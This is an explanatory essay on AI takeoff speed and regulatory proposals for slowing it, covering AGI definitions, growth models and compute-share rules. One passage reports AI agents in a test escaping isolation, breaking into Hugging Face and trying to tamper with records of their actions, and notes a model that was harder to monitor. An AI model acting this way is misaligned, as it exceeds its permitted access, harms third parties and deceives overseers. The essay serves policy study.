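# Whether regulation could slow the move from general to superhuman AI

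## From general to superhuman AI: what there is to slow

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Whether governments could lengthen takeoff became a practical question in 2026, when the heads of two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, called for limits on the move to superhuman AI.

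Takeoff might be short because AI research is itself intellectual work. A system that can do most such work can help design its successor, which can then help more with the next one. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. It comes in degrees, from partial, as when AI writes the code and people choose the experiments, to full, when no human takes part. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats a partial loop as already running, since AI companies report that their own models speed up their research. A loop strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more chips or human researchers would produce a software-driven "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses that phrase for an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors, who include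 the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, think the early evidence makes one possible.

Debugging illustrates the difference between the levels. When a new model turns out worse than expected, the developer has to find the fault in the code, data or settings. The best systems of 2026 can find many such faults, but Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. An AGI would do about as well as those researchers, and would also be able to handle a contract dispute or a set of accounts. A superintelligence would find the fault almost at once, along with others that nobody had suspected, and might then replace the whole training method with one that human researchers could not follow in the time they had. This can lead to recursive self-improvement, because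 the repaired training run produces the model that does the next round of debugging.

### Why "after AGI" has no starting date

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials do not formally claim AGI. A reporter asked Brockman whether he was officially announcing AGI. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), he replied that the term no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual idea. An earlier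 version of that agreement attached consequences to the arrival of AGI, but the companies have since replaced that trigger with a fixed term.

Three days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia made the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, declared that AGI had arrived. It was his third such declaration, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he left that test out of his September post. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, objected that Huang had given no evidence or definition and had a financial interest in the answer. Marcus prefers to compare AI with a well-educated adult. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, turned that standard into ten tests, including mastering a new video game within hours and writing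 a screenplay of Oscar quality. The consultancy Forrester replied in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the ten look more like tests of superintelligence. Forrester has a point about the screenplay, since very few well-educated adults could write one of that quality.

The test results do not settle the matter either. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. With that reasoning kept, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn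 any human skill as efficiently as a human does. It still declined to call Astra AGI because the benchmark's environments, unlike the world, are closed and rule-bound.

OpenAI's founding Charter sets a different standard, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The evidence that AI has met this standard is weaker. Business Standard lists scores of 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one of multi-step workflows, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked lower than its predecessor had on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Without human scores for comparison, these figures show little about whether AI outperforms humans, but they are hard to read as a clear pass. The Charter's definition also requires autonomy. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that GPT-5.6,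 the model before Astra, moved his old playlists from one music service to another, but that he supervised it for three hours.

The disputants mostly agree on what Astra did but disagree on what "AGI" means. That disagreement would matter a great deal for a law that took effect "at AGI", because every developer close to the threshold would have a reason to argue about the definition, much as the parties to a contract with an AGI clause would.

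Uneven ability makes the date even harder to determine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as human-level performance across all cognitive domains. A system could far surpass people in several domains before it reaches human level in the last one. Astra already looks somewhat like this. OpenAI rates it "critical" in cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, yet it gets stuck on debugging that a human researcher can finish. Chan and colleagues expect that superhuman skill in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity could come long before general superhuman ability, which they consider good news because society would have more time to respond.

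The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses narrower milestones. Its *How to pace the US frontier* treats the automated coder as the most important one. This is AI that fully automates software engineering, to the point where a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. The takeoff ends with "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For an example calculation, the group puts 1.5 years between the two milestones if development runs at full speed.

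These milestones suit a regulator better than AGI does because they concern the work that drives the takeoff. An AI system that automated all the programming at Anthropic or OpenAI would speed up progress even if it wrote bad screenplays. But the milestones are hard to observe. No company has to make the choice between its engineers and its AI in public, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the field has no agreed measure of how far AI research is automated. The AI Futures Project worries that by the time everyone accepts that the automated coder exists, developers may have passed more dangerous milestones. Its members' median estimates for when the automated coder will arrive range from 2027 to 2030.

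### Stopping, holding and stretching

People who want to "slow AI down" can want different things. A government may try to stop the step to superhuman AI by forbidding the development of superintelligence until some condition is met, such as proof that it would be safe. It may try to hold AI at a chosen level by letting developers build and sell systems only up to a ceiling, which it could raise later. Or it may try to stretch the step out, so that it takes developers five years, for example, instead of one.

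The three aims fail in different ways. A stop fails if a single capable developer carries on somewhere, which is why Scher and colleagues insist that a halt must cover all countries. They also want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, so that the takeoff never begins. A hold depends on measuring how capable a model is, and a developer near the ceiling benefits if its model looks weaker than it is. Stretching can partly succeed, since a regulator who aims for twelve extra months may still gain six.

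If a rule stretches the takeoff, it also matters when the extra time comes. A rule that delayed the automated coder by two years and then had no further effect would postpone the takeoff without lengthening it. The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most useful late in the takeoff, when the risk of going too fast is highest and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. But it also sees reasons to start early. Regulators need practice, and a government that plans to wait for the automated coder may change its mind before then.

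In practice these aims overlap. A ceiling that no government ever raises amounts to a stop, and a short pause during a takeoff lengthens it. "Pacing", a common term in the debate since 2026, refers to deliberately delaying AI above a given capability without ending development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says explicitly that he does not mean a halt to training or technical progress.

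### What general AI changes for a regulator

The largest change is that AI could do the research itself. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one such company's computers could do the work of at least millions of them. How much faster research would then go is uncertain, since experiments would still need computing power and time. Regulation would also have a different target, because progress could come from software improvements rather than new hardware. New chips and data centres take years to build, and outsiders can see data centres being built. A developer can use a software improvement in its research almost immediately, on machines it already owns. Developers also use their newest systems internally before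 selling them, so much of the move to superhuman AI could happen with no public sign.

The danger also becomes easier to demonstrate. Amodei thinks that proposals to slow down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He can now point to an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable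 swarm with the same disposition could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That forecast is his own judgement, and the incident does not establish it. The incident does give regulators recorded misbehaviour to examine, whereas the argument in 2023 rested largely on reasoning about future systems.

This advantage may not last. OpenAI acknowledged to Axios that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. If the decline continues in later models, researchers will see less of what the systems they study are doing as those systems become more dangerous.

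The expected gains from AI also grow as it advances, which makes restraint harder. Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, so delay could also harm patients. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might threaten or take preemptive action. Chan and colleagues allow that the gains could come slowly, because scientific experiments and supply chains take time however capable the AI is. That may not make a slowdown much easier politically, since governments and investors will act on the gains they expect.

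Finally, a trained model is a file. Anyone who obtains the file and has enough chips can run the model without repeating the training, and a competitor who can't get the file can still train its own system on the model's answers (distillation). The AI Futures Project judges that American developers are far from secure against the intelligence services of a major state. A rule about how a company may use its finished model would not restrict whoever stole a copy. But the risk of copying is also one of the group's main arguments for slowing down. It argues that Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, so if American companies built less capable ones for a while, there would be less to copy and more time to improve security.

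### The main positions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work, wants an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that prohibits developing superintelligence until it can be done safely, which they say could take decades. The AI Futures Project wants a slowdown, with outside auditors working inside the companies to verify it. The slowdown would start with American law and extend to other countries as soon as possible.

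Amodei proposes pacing AI progress, with legal backing. He has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and he asks governments to require the same of other frontier developers. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, followed by global coordination where possible. He believes that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. In a statement from the autumn of 2026, OpenAI calls for evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and for developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. It says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

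The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, favours preparing for a fast takeoff without committing to slow it. President Donald Trump opposes slowing down. When Astra came out, his administration had a voluntary agreement with the companies for reviewing new models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reported that the agreement's details were not public. Brockman called it "a very good partnership" and declined to explain how it worked.

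## How fast the step could go when AI does the research

A fast takeoff would begin inside a frontier developer. The company finishes a model and uses copies of it to write code, run experiments and check results. Those copies find ways to train a better model on the same machines, or to run an equally good one more cheaply. The company then has better automated researchers, or more of them, to work on the next model. Older technologies also helped improve themselves. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which power the tools that engineers use to design better chips. AI may differ in how much of the work it takes over from people. As AI does a larger share of the research, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next one.

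### Software, more chips and better chips

AI progress comes from software, meaning algorithms, code and training data, and from hardware, as developers buy more chips and each new chip does more than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. It also cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount.

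One way to compare software and compute is by their effect on the time horizon, a measure from the non-profit METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in this horizon and compute for the rest. If a developer's stock of chips stopped growing, its models' time horizon would therefore grow at less than half the recent rate, unless faster software progress made up the difference.

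Hardware also has feedback loops. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, and AI already helps engineers design chips. These loops are slower because they depend on construction, so in most models of a sudden takeoff the stock of chips is fixed, and the question is whether software progress alone could keep accelerating. This makes sustained acceleration harder in the models than it would be in reality, as long as companies keep buying chips.

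### A simple model of the loop

Economists describe the software loop with an equation from the theory of economic growth. Let A stand for the level of the software and R for the amount of research that goes into improving it. Then, apart from a constant,

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more research is done. Doubling the research doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by less if λ is lower, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The higher β is, the more research each further improvement takes. For example, developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and after that they have to find gains elsewhere.

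As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, R grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Each improvement then adds researchers, which raises the growth rate, but also uses up easy ideas, which lowers it. Progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1 and continues at a steady rate if it is exactly 1. Below 1, progress slows down even if AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a machine able to design better machines would not necessarily bring about an intelligence explosion, because ideas may get harder to find too quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" bring one about.

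Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. Each time A doubles, the extra research multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by about 2, so progress becomes 31% faster. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. The second doubling then takes about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

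The result is sensitive to the inputs. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed depends on the difference between λ and β. Halving both would leave the ratio unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would then take about 32 months. A λ of 1.40 also looks high, since it implies that doubling the research more than doubles the pace, even though Chan and colleagues list duplicated work among the obstacles.

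Training time is another obstacle. The ninth doubling in the example takes about two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more. Developers could partly get around this by improving a model repeatedly after its main training run, or by finding faster ways to train, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much that would help. However, their example could also understate the speed, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when a company first adds millions of automated researchers to its few thousand human ones.

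### Estimates of the ratio

Nobody has yet observed a fully automated AI company, so researchers estimate λ/β from past data by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. If the two rates are equal, λ/β is 1.

In Forethought's 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put the returns to software research between 1 and 4, and concluded that feedback loops could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects other central estimates, which run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. The estimate for language models is the most relevant to current AI, and its range of uncertainty, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above 1. Most of the other ranges include values both above and below 1.

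The historical record may make the ratio look too high, because compute grew rapidly over the same years and some software gains depended on it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute but small ones when they train with little. With a fixed stock of chips, such gains would be harder to achieve. But the ratio may also look too low, because most estimates leave out improvements developers make after the main training run.

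A deeper problem is that the simple model treats researchers as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* tries to avoid this by splitting progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but the tasks that still need people hold up the research. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. A lasting acceleration therefore needs both to improve quickly enough.

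On recent data, capability scores 3.45 and efficiency 1.07. Each has to exceed 1, and the uncertainty is large enough that either could fall below that threshold. When the study varied its inputs across the published evidence, 49% of 200,000 simulated cases led to an explosion. According to the study, this figure should not be read as a probability because the inputs are too noisy and come from the past.

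Knowing only how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurred in none of the simulated cases with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, but in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten. The condition for an explosion describes where progress eventually leads, so the simulations don't show when an explosion would happen.

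### Whether experiments hold AI researchers back

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need compute. A company with a million automated researchers and no spare chips could not test their ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace compute. They used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, they can probably substitute one for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits what the company can do.

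In Whitfill and Wu's basic version, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute was 2.58. At that value, more AI labour could make up for limited compute, for example by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. But larger models may need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu also ran a version that counts how many experiments near the size of the best current models a company can afford. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and software alone could cause an explosion only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. But then human researchers could have started an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

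Both results rest on thin data, and the one that counts frontier experiments is especially fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. In effect, they assumed that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make their estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that almost reverses the ratio, with about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, although the categories may not match exactly.

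Better algorithms let researchers do more with the same chips, but Whitfill and Wu argue that they also make the largest training runs more efficient. Companies then train more capable models, and a frontier-sized experiment takes up as large a share of their chips as before. Learning more from small experiments would help more. If researchers can predict a full-sized result from a run a thousandth of the size, they can test a thousand ideas with the computing power that one full-sized run would take. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and AI might become better at this than people.

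The 2026 papers have not resolved the dispute. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, and Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They also note that many past algorithmic improvements helped mainly at large scale, which suggests that compute could limit progress. In an extreme case, better algorithms would eventually stop improving AI unless developers also trained with more compute. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out compute for experiments and training, so its 49% figure does not account for this limit.

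AI companies could do much to settle how research progress depends on labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. An easier option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### What AI already does inside the companies

AI already does a large part of the work. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Anthropic also reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work by itself in August 2026, with people supervising only at a high level. The share was 1% in March.

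The 26% figure is stronger evidence than the code figure, since a company can automate most of its code-writing without doing research much faster. Anthropic calculated the 26% by sorting its work into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time it took, and rating how far AI had automated it. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the company published only the totals. Outsiders cannot check the ratings or see whether the remaining 74% includes tasks that would slow down all the others.

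There are also signs that AI is beginning to contribute judgement. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared decisions about AI research, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. That shows OpenAI is willing to devote far more of its compute to automated work, but it doesn't measure the resulting progress.

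METR's time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues extrapolate that trend and project that AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. They call the extrapolation tentative. It also assumes that success on test tasks carries over to work at a real company, which has not always happened.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution to research is already enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

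The gain so far appears to be smaller than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A 15% gain per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration.

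The staff's estimate is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a faster engineer speeds up only part of the research. Both points suggest the true figure was below 9%. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, so it supports a judgement about the recent past but not about the near future. It is consistent with the 49% of simulated cases, which concern where the trends could eventually lead.

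### Whether faster AI research would mean superhuman AI

A company could automate AI research and still lack a system that outperforms people at most other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities than in all abilities at once. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as it can in programming, mathematics and many kinds of optimisation. Work in biology depends on slower and less reliable feedback from the physical world.

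Progress could also come in spurts. If AI speeds up only some parts of model training, the other parts soon determine the pace. Some improvements have a limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, no matter how capable the AI that rewrites it is.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) goes further and doubts that automated research inside a data centre would quickly lead to general superintelligence. In his view, a system can only get good at solving problems if it has a source of them, and the main source is slow and costly work in the real world. This fits the way developers train AI on tasks with checkable answers. But Reed's argument depends on little carrying over from one field to another. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover, say, a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in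 every field.

The economist Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, thinks that AGI or even superintelligence has certainly arrived, yet the world has stayed much the same. That counts against the idea that very capable AI transforms society overnight. A regulator can learn less from it about progress inside the companies, because customers and institutions can take a long time to use what developers already have.

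### How much time a regulator would have

If software alone can sustain the acceleration, the step would take little time. In an example from Chan and colleagues, it takes about 17 months to go from full automation of AI research to a tenfold pace. The AI Futures Project's example calculation gives a similar figure, 1.5 years, but counts from an earlier point, the automated coder, so neither is evidence for the other. The group also says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff.

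In Chan and colleagues' example, the first two doublings take about eight months and the last four take about three, so most of the change comes near the end. A legislature that waited for clear evidence of acceleration might have only a few months left to pass a law and put it into effect.

If experiments or training runs need ever more compute, progress depends on the supply of chips, and the step from general to superhuman AI probably takes years. That is still fast compared with lawmaking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips more than triples each year. But regulators could anticipate much of the progress by tracking the growth of data centres.

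A narrow acceleration would give different regulators different amounts of time. Cybersecurity regulators might have months, while those who license medicines might have years. If Reed is right, there may be no sudden step to general superintelligence, because AI would have to improve through use in the wider economy, where the public could see it happening.

Governments cannot yet tell which of these cases they face. They would learn most from knowing how fast efficiency improves at the frontier and how companies divide their spending between researchers, experiments and running AI. Developers keep most of this data private, so a company could pass the 15% threshold without anyone outside it knowing.

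## Rules that limit the speed of AI research

A government could slow the software loop by limiting its inputs, without first finding out how fast the loop runs. Automated research needs computing power and capable models, and the main proposals of 2026 each limit one of the two.

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposals in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI research. One of the project's four options would limit the risk that a company may create. The other three would limit the speed of research through a temporary halt, minimum shares of compute for other uses, or an age limit on the models that do the research. The project wrote the proposals in less than a week and calls them tentative.

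### Reserving all compute for customers

The simplest option is a temporary halt, in which the government forbids developers to make their best models more capable, including models they use only internally. One way to enforce the ban is to make each company use all its computing power on inference for outside customers. The company could keep selling its existing models, but it would have no chips left to train a new one, run experiments or operate automated researchers. Any chips that customers did not need would stand idle. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose such a halt with almost no preparation. It sees the halt as a stopgap until the government can bring in rules that allow training, and might skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away.

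Companies could shorten the delay caused by a halt, but not eliminate it, by preparing in advance. Developers train models partly on material that other models have produced, such as programming problems with checked solutions. A company that expected a halt could have its best models produce a large stock of this material beforehand, then start training on it the day the halt ended. If producing the material normally takes two months, a company that did it all in advance would still lose at least ten months of a twelve-month halt.

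Human researchers would also go on working, and the AI Futures Project expects them to keep finding ways to run existing models on less compute. They could probably test some ideas on the company's ordinary service to customers, which the rule permits. These gains would let the company serve more customers during the halt and run more automated researchers afterwards. The company would also have installed new chips during the halt, so research could restart at a faster pace than before. Researchers call this build-up of unused compute and knowledge an overhang.

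Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes developers can build it safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that these reasons support different conclusions. If Amodei worries only that rivals would continue, he should favour a pause that included everyone. If he would oppose even that pause, his case rests on the expected benefits and on developers' ability to build the technology safely, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why he thinks Anthropic can do so.

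### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The second option lets training resume on a small scale. Each company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research. That would leave at most 5% for everything that makes its models more capable, including training, experiments and automated researchers. Either minimum could slow progress by itself if the government set it high enough. The AI Futures Project combines them so that companies keep earning money while safety research gets more compute than it otherwise would.

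A developer could get around the customer share by selling compute to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. It could also train new models on records of its customers' queries and its models' answers. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on anything they keep from serving customers. Auditors with wide access inside the companies would check both promises. Customers that are themselves AI developers would need a separate rule, because their use of the model counts as outside inference but may still be frontier research.

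The safety share raises a harder problem, because safety research and capability research overlap. For example, researchers can use a tool that shows why a model gave a wrong answer to find out whether the model was being deceptive, and also to fix errors that make it less useful. A regulator who had to classify this work would know less about it than the company, which would have a reason to call it safety research.

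The AI Futures Project tries to avoid this decision by proposing that companies be required to publish the results of everything they run on the safety share, along with most of the code. If a company used the share for capability research, it would pay the whole cost while its competitors got the benefit for free. Auditors would then only have to check that the company had published the work, not judge what the work was for.

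However, a company will not want to run safety experiments on its best models and methods if it must then reveal how they work, and experiments on older systems may be less informative about the ones that matter. The group suggests starting with a share of about 5%, low enough that little would go wrong if companies spent it all on capabilities. Companies could keep some details secret, such as a model's architecture, and could ask auditors for further exceptions. The government would raise the share towards 25% once the rule was producing more safety progress than capability progress. Even then, any capability advance that companies published would also help developers abroad, whom the rule does not bind.

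Alternatively, companies could keep the safety research private, and auditors would confirm that it concerns safety, estimate how much it would improve the company's own models, and adjust the required share accordingly. This would protect trade secrets, but auditors would have to decide what counts as safety research, a judgment that publication was meant to avoid. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz likes the idea of a minimum for safety research but sees "obvious problems" in defining what counts.

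The Institute for Progress proposes a conditional version of the same idea. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks, and at what level. A company would face incentives to move resources into serving customers, building applications or making automated research safer only if it passed that level. The institute counts talented staff as well as compute among those resources, since a rule about chips alone would leave the company's best engineers free to work on efficiency.

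### How much a smaller share would slow research

The growth model gives a rough estimate of the effect, since its pace of progress depends on research input raised to the power λ. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.5, which allows for a good deal of duplicated work, and that a rule cuts research input to a tenth. The pace then falls to the square root of a tenth, or about 32%, of what it would have been. Every stage takes about 3.2 times as long, so a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months lasts 57.

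A cut to a tenth roughly matches the AI Futures Project's assumptions. The group allows 5% for capability research and assumes that discoveries from safety research are worth another 5%. But the cut is this large only for a company that would otherwise spend all its compute on research. If half of its compute already went to customers, the same rule would reduce research input to a fifth, and the 18 months would become about 40 months.

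The result depends even more on λ. At 1.40, the value in Chan and colleagues' example, a cut to a tenth would make every stage 25 times as long, and the 18 months would become almost 38 years. That is hard to believe. Researchers estimate λ from periods when research was growing, but a company that suddenly had to cut back would drop its least promising experiments first, so its progress would probably fall by less than the formula implies.

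These calculations also assume a fixed stock of chips. A rule that sets percentages lets research compute grow with the company's total compute. If the company's chips tripled every year, the first illustration would give a takeoff of about 13 months without the rule and 28 months with it. The rule would still roughly double the time, but would add 15 months instead of 39. To maintain the slowdown, a regulator would have to keep lowering the share left for research. The AI Futures Project plans for such adjustments and would base them on measurements of the capabilities of companies' models, including unreleased ones.

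*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also suggests that limits on compute would slow progress in software. In its theoretical model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of AI models' time horizon. That growth would slow by less if software progress did not depend on compute. The study tested part of the theoretical model on two families of openly available AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the time horizon rose with training compute as predicted. However, models in the same family use much the same algorithms, so the test supports the link between training compute and ability better than the link between research compute and new algorithms.

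### When the extra time comes

The AI Futures Project made its own projections with the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI research speeds up as AI takes it over. It assumed that the 70% and 25% minimums would begin once the automated coder arrived, and it used the median estimates of two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for what would happen without the rule. It found that most of the extra time from fixed shares comes while AI capabilities are still relatively low. The group considers this a serious drawback because it wants the extra time late in the takeoff.

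A rule based on a fixed share would lengthen every stage by roughly the same factor, so it would add the most time to the early stages, which are the longest. In Chan and colleagues' example, the first doubling of the software takes 4.5 months and the ninth takes about two weeks. If a rule made both take 3.2 times as long, it would add almost ten months to the first doubling but only about one month to the ninth.

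The AI Futures Project expects that starting the rule earlier would delay the automated coder but do less to lengthen the takeoff that follows. Whether an earlier start is better depends on how much of the danger comes before the automated coder and how much comes after.

Any precise number of months from these projections deserves caution. An earlier version of the model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model. Much of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it can do all the coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model and criticises its sensitivity to one of them, which determines whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. Changing that parameter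 could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This criticism applies more to when the takeoff begins than to how a rule would affect it. The finding about early and late stages is also more reliable than the forecasts because it follows from simple arithmetic.

### Letting only older models do research

The third option limits which models companies can use in AI research, rather than limiting compute. Under the AI Futures Project's best guess at the rule, a company could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. If a model finished training in January, the company could offer it to customers at once but could not use it to help build its successors until October. The company could keep training new models in the meantime, but each gain in ability would take nine months to feed back into research, so AI research would speed up more slowly.

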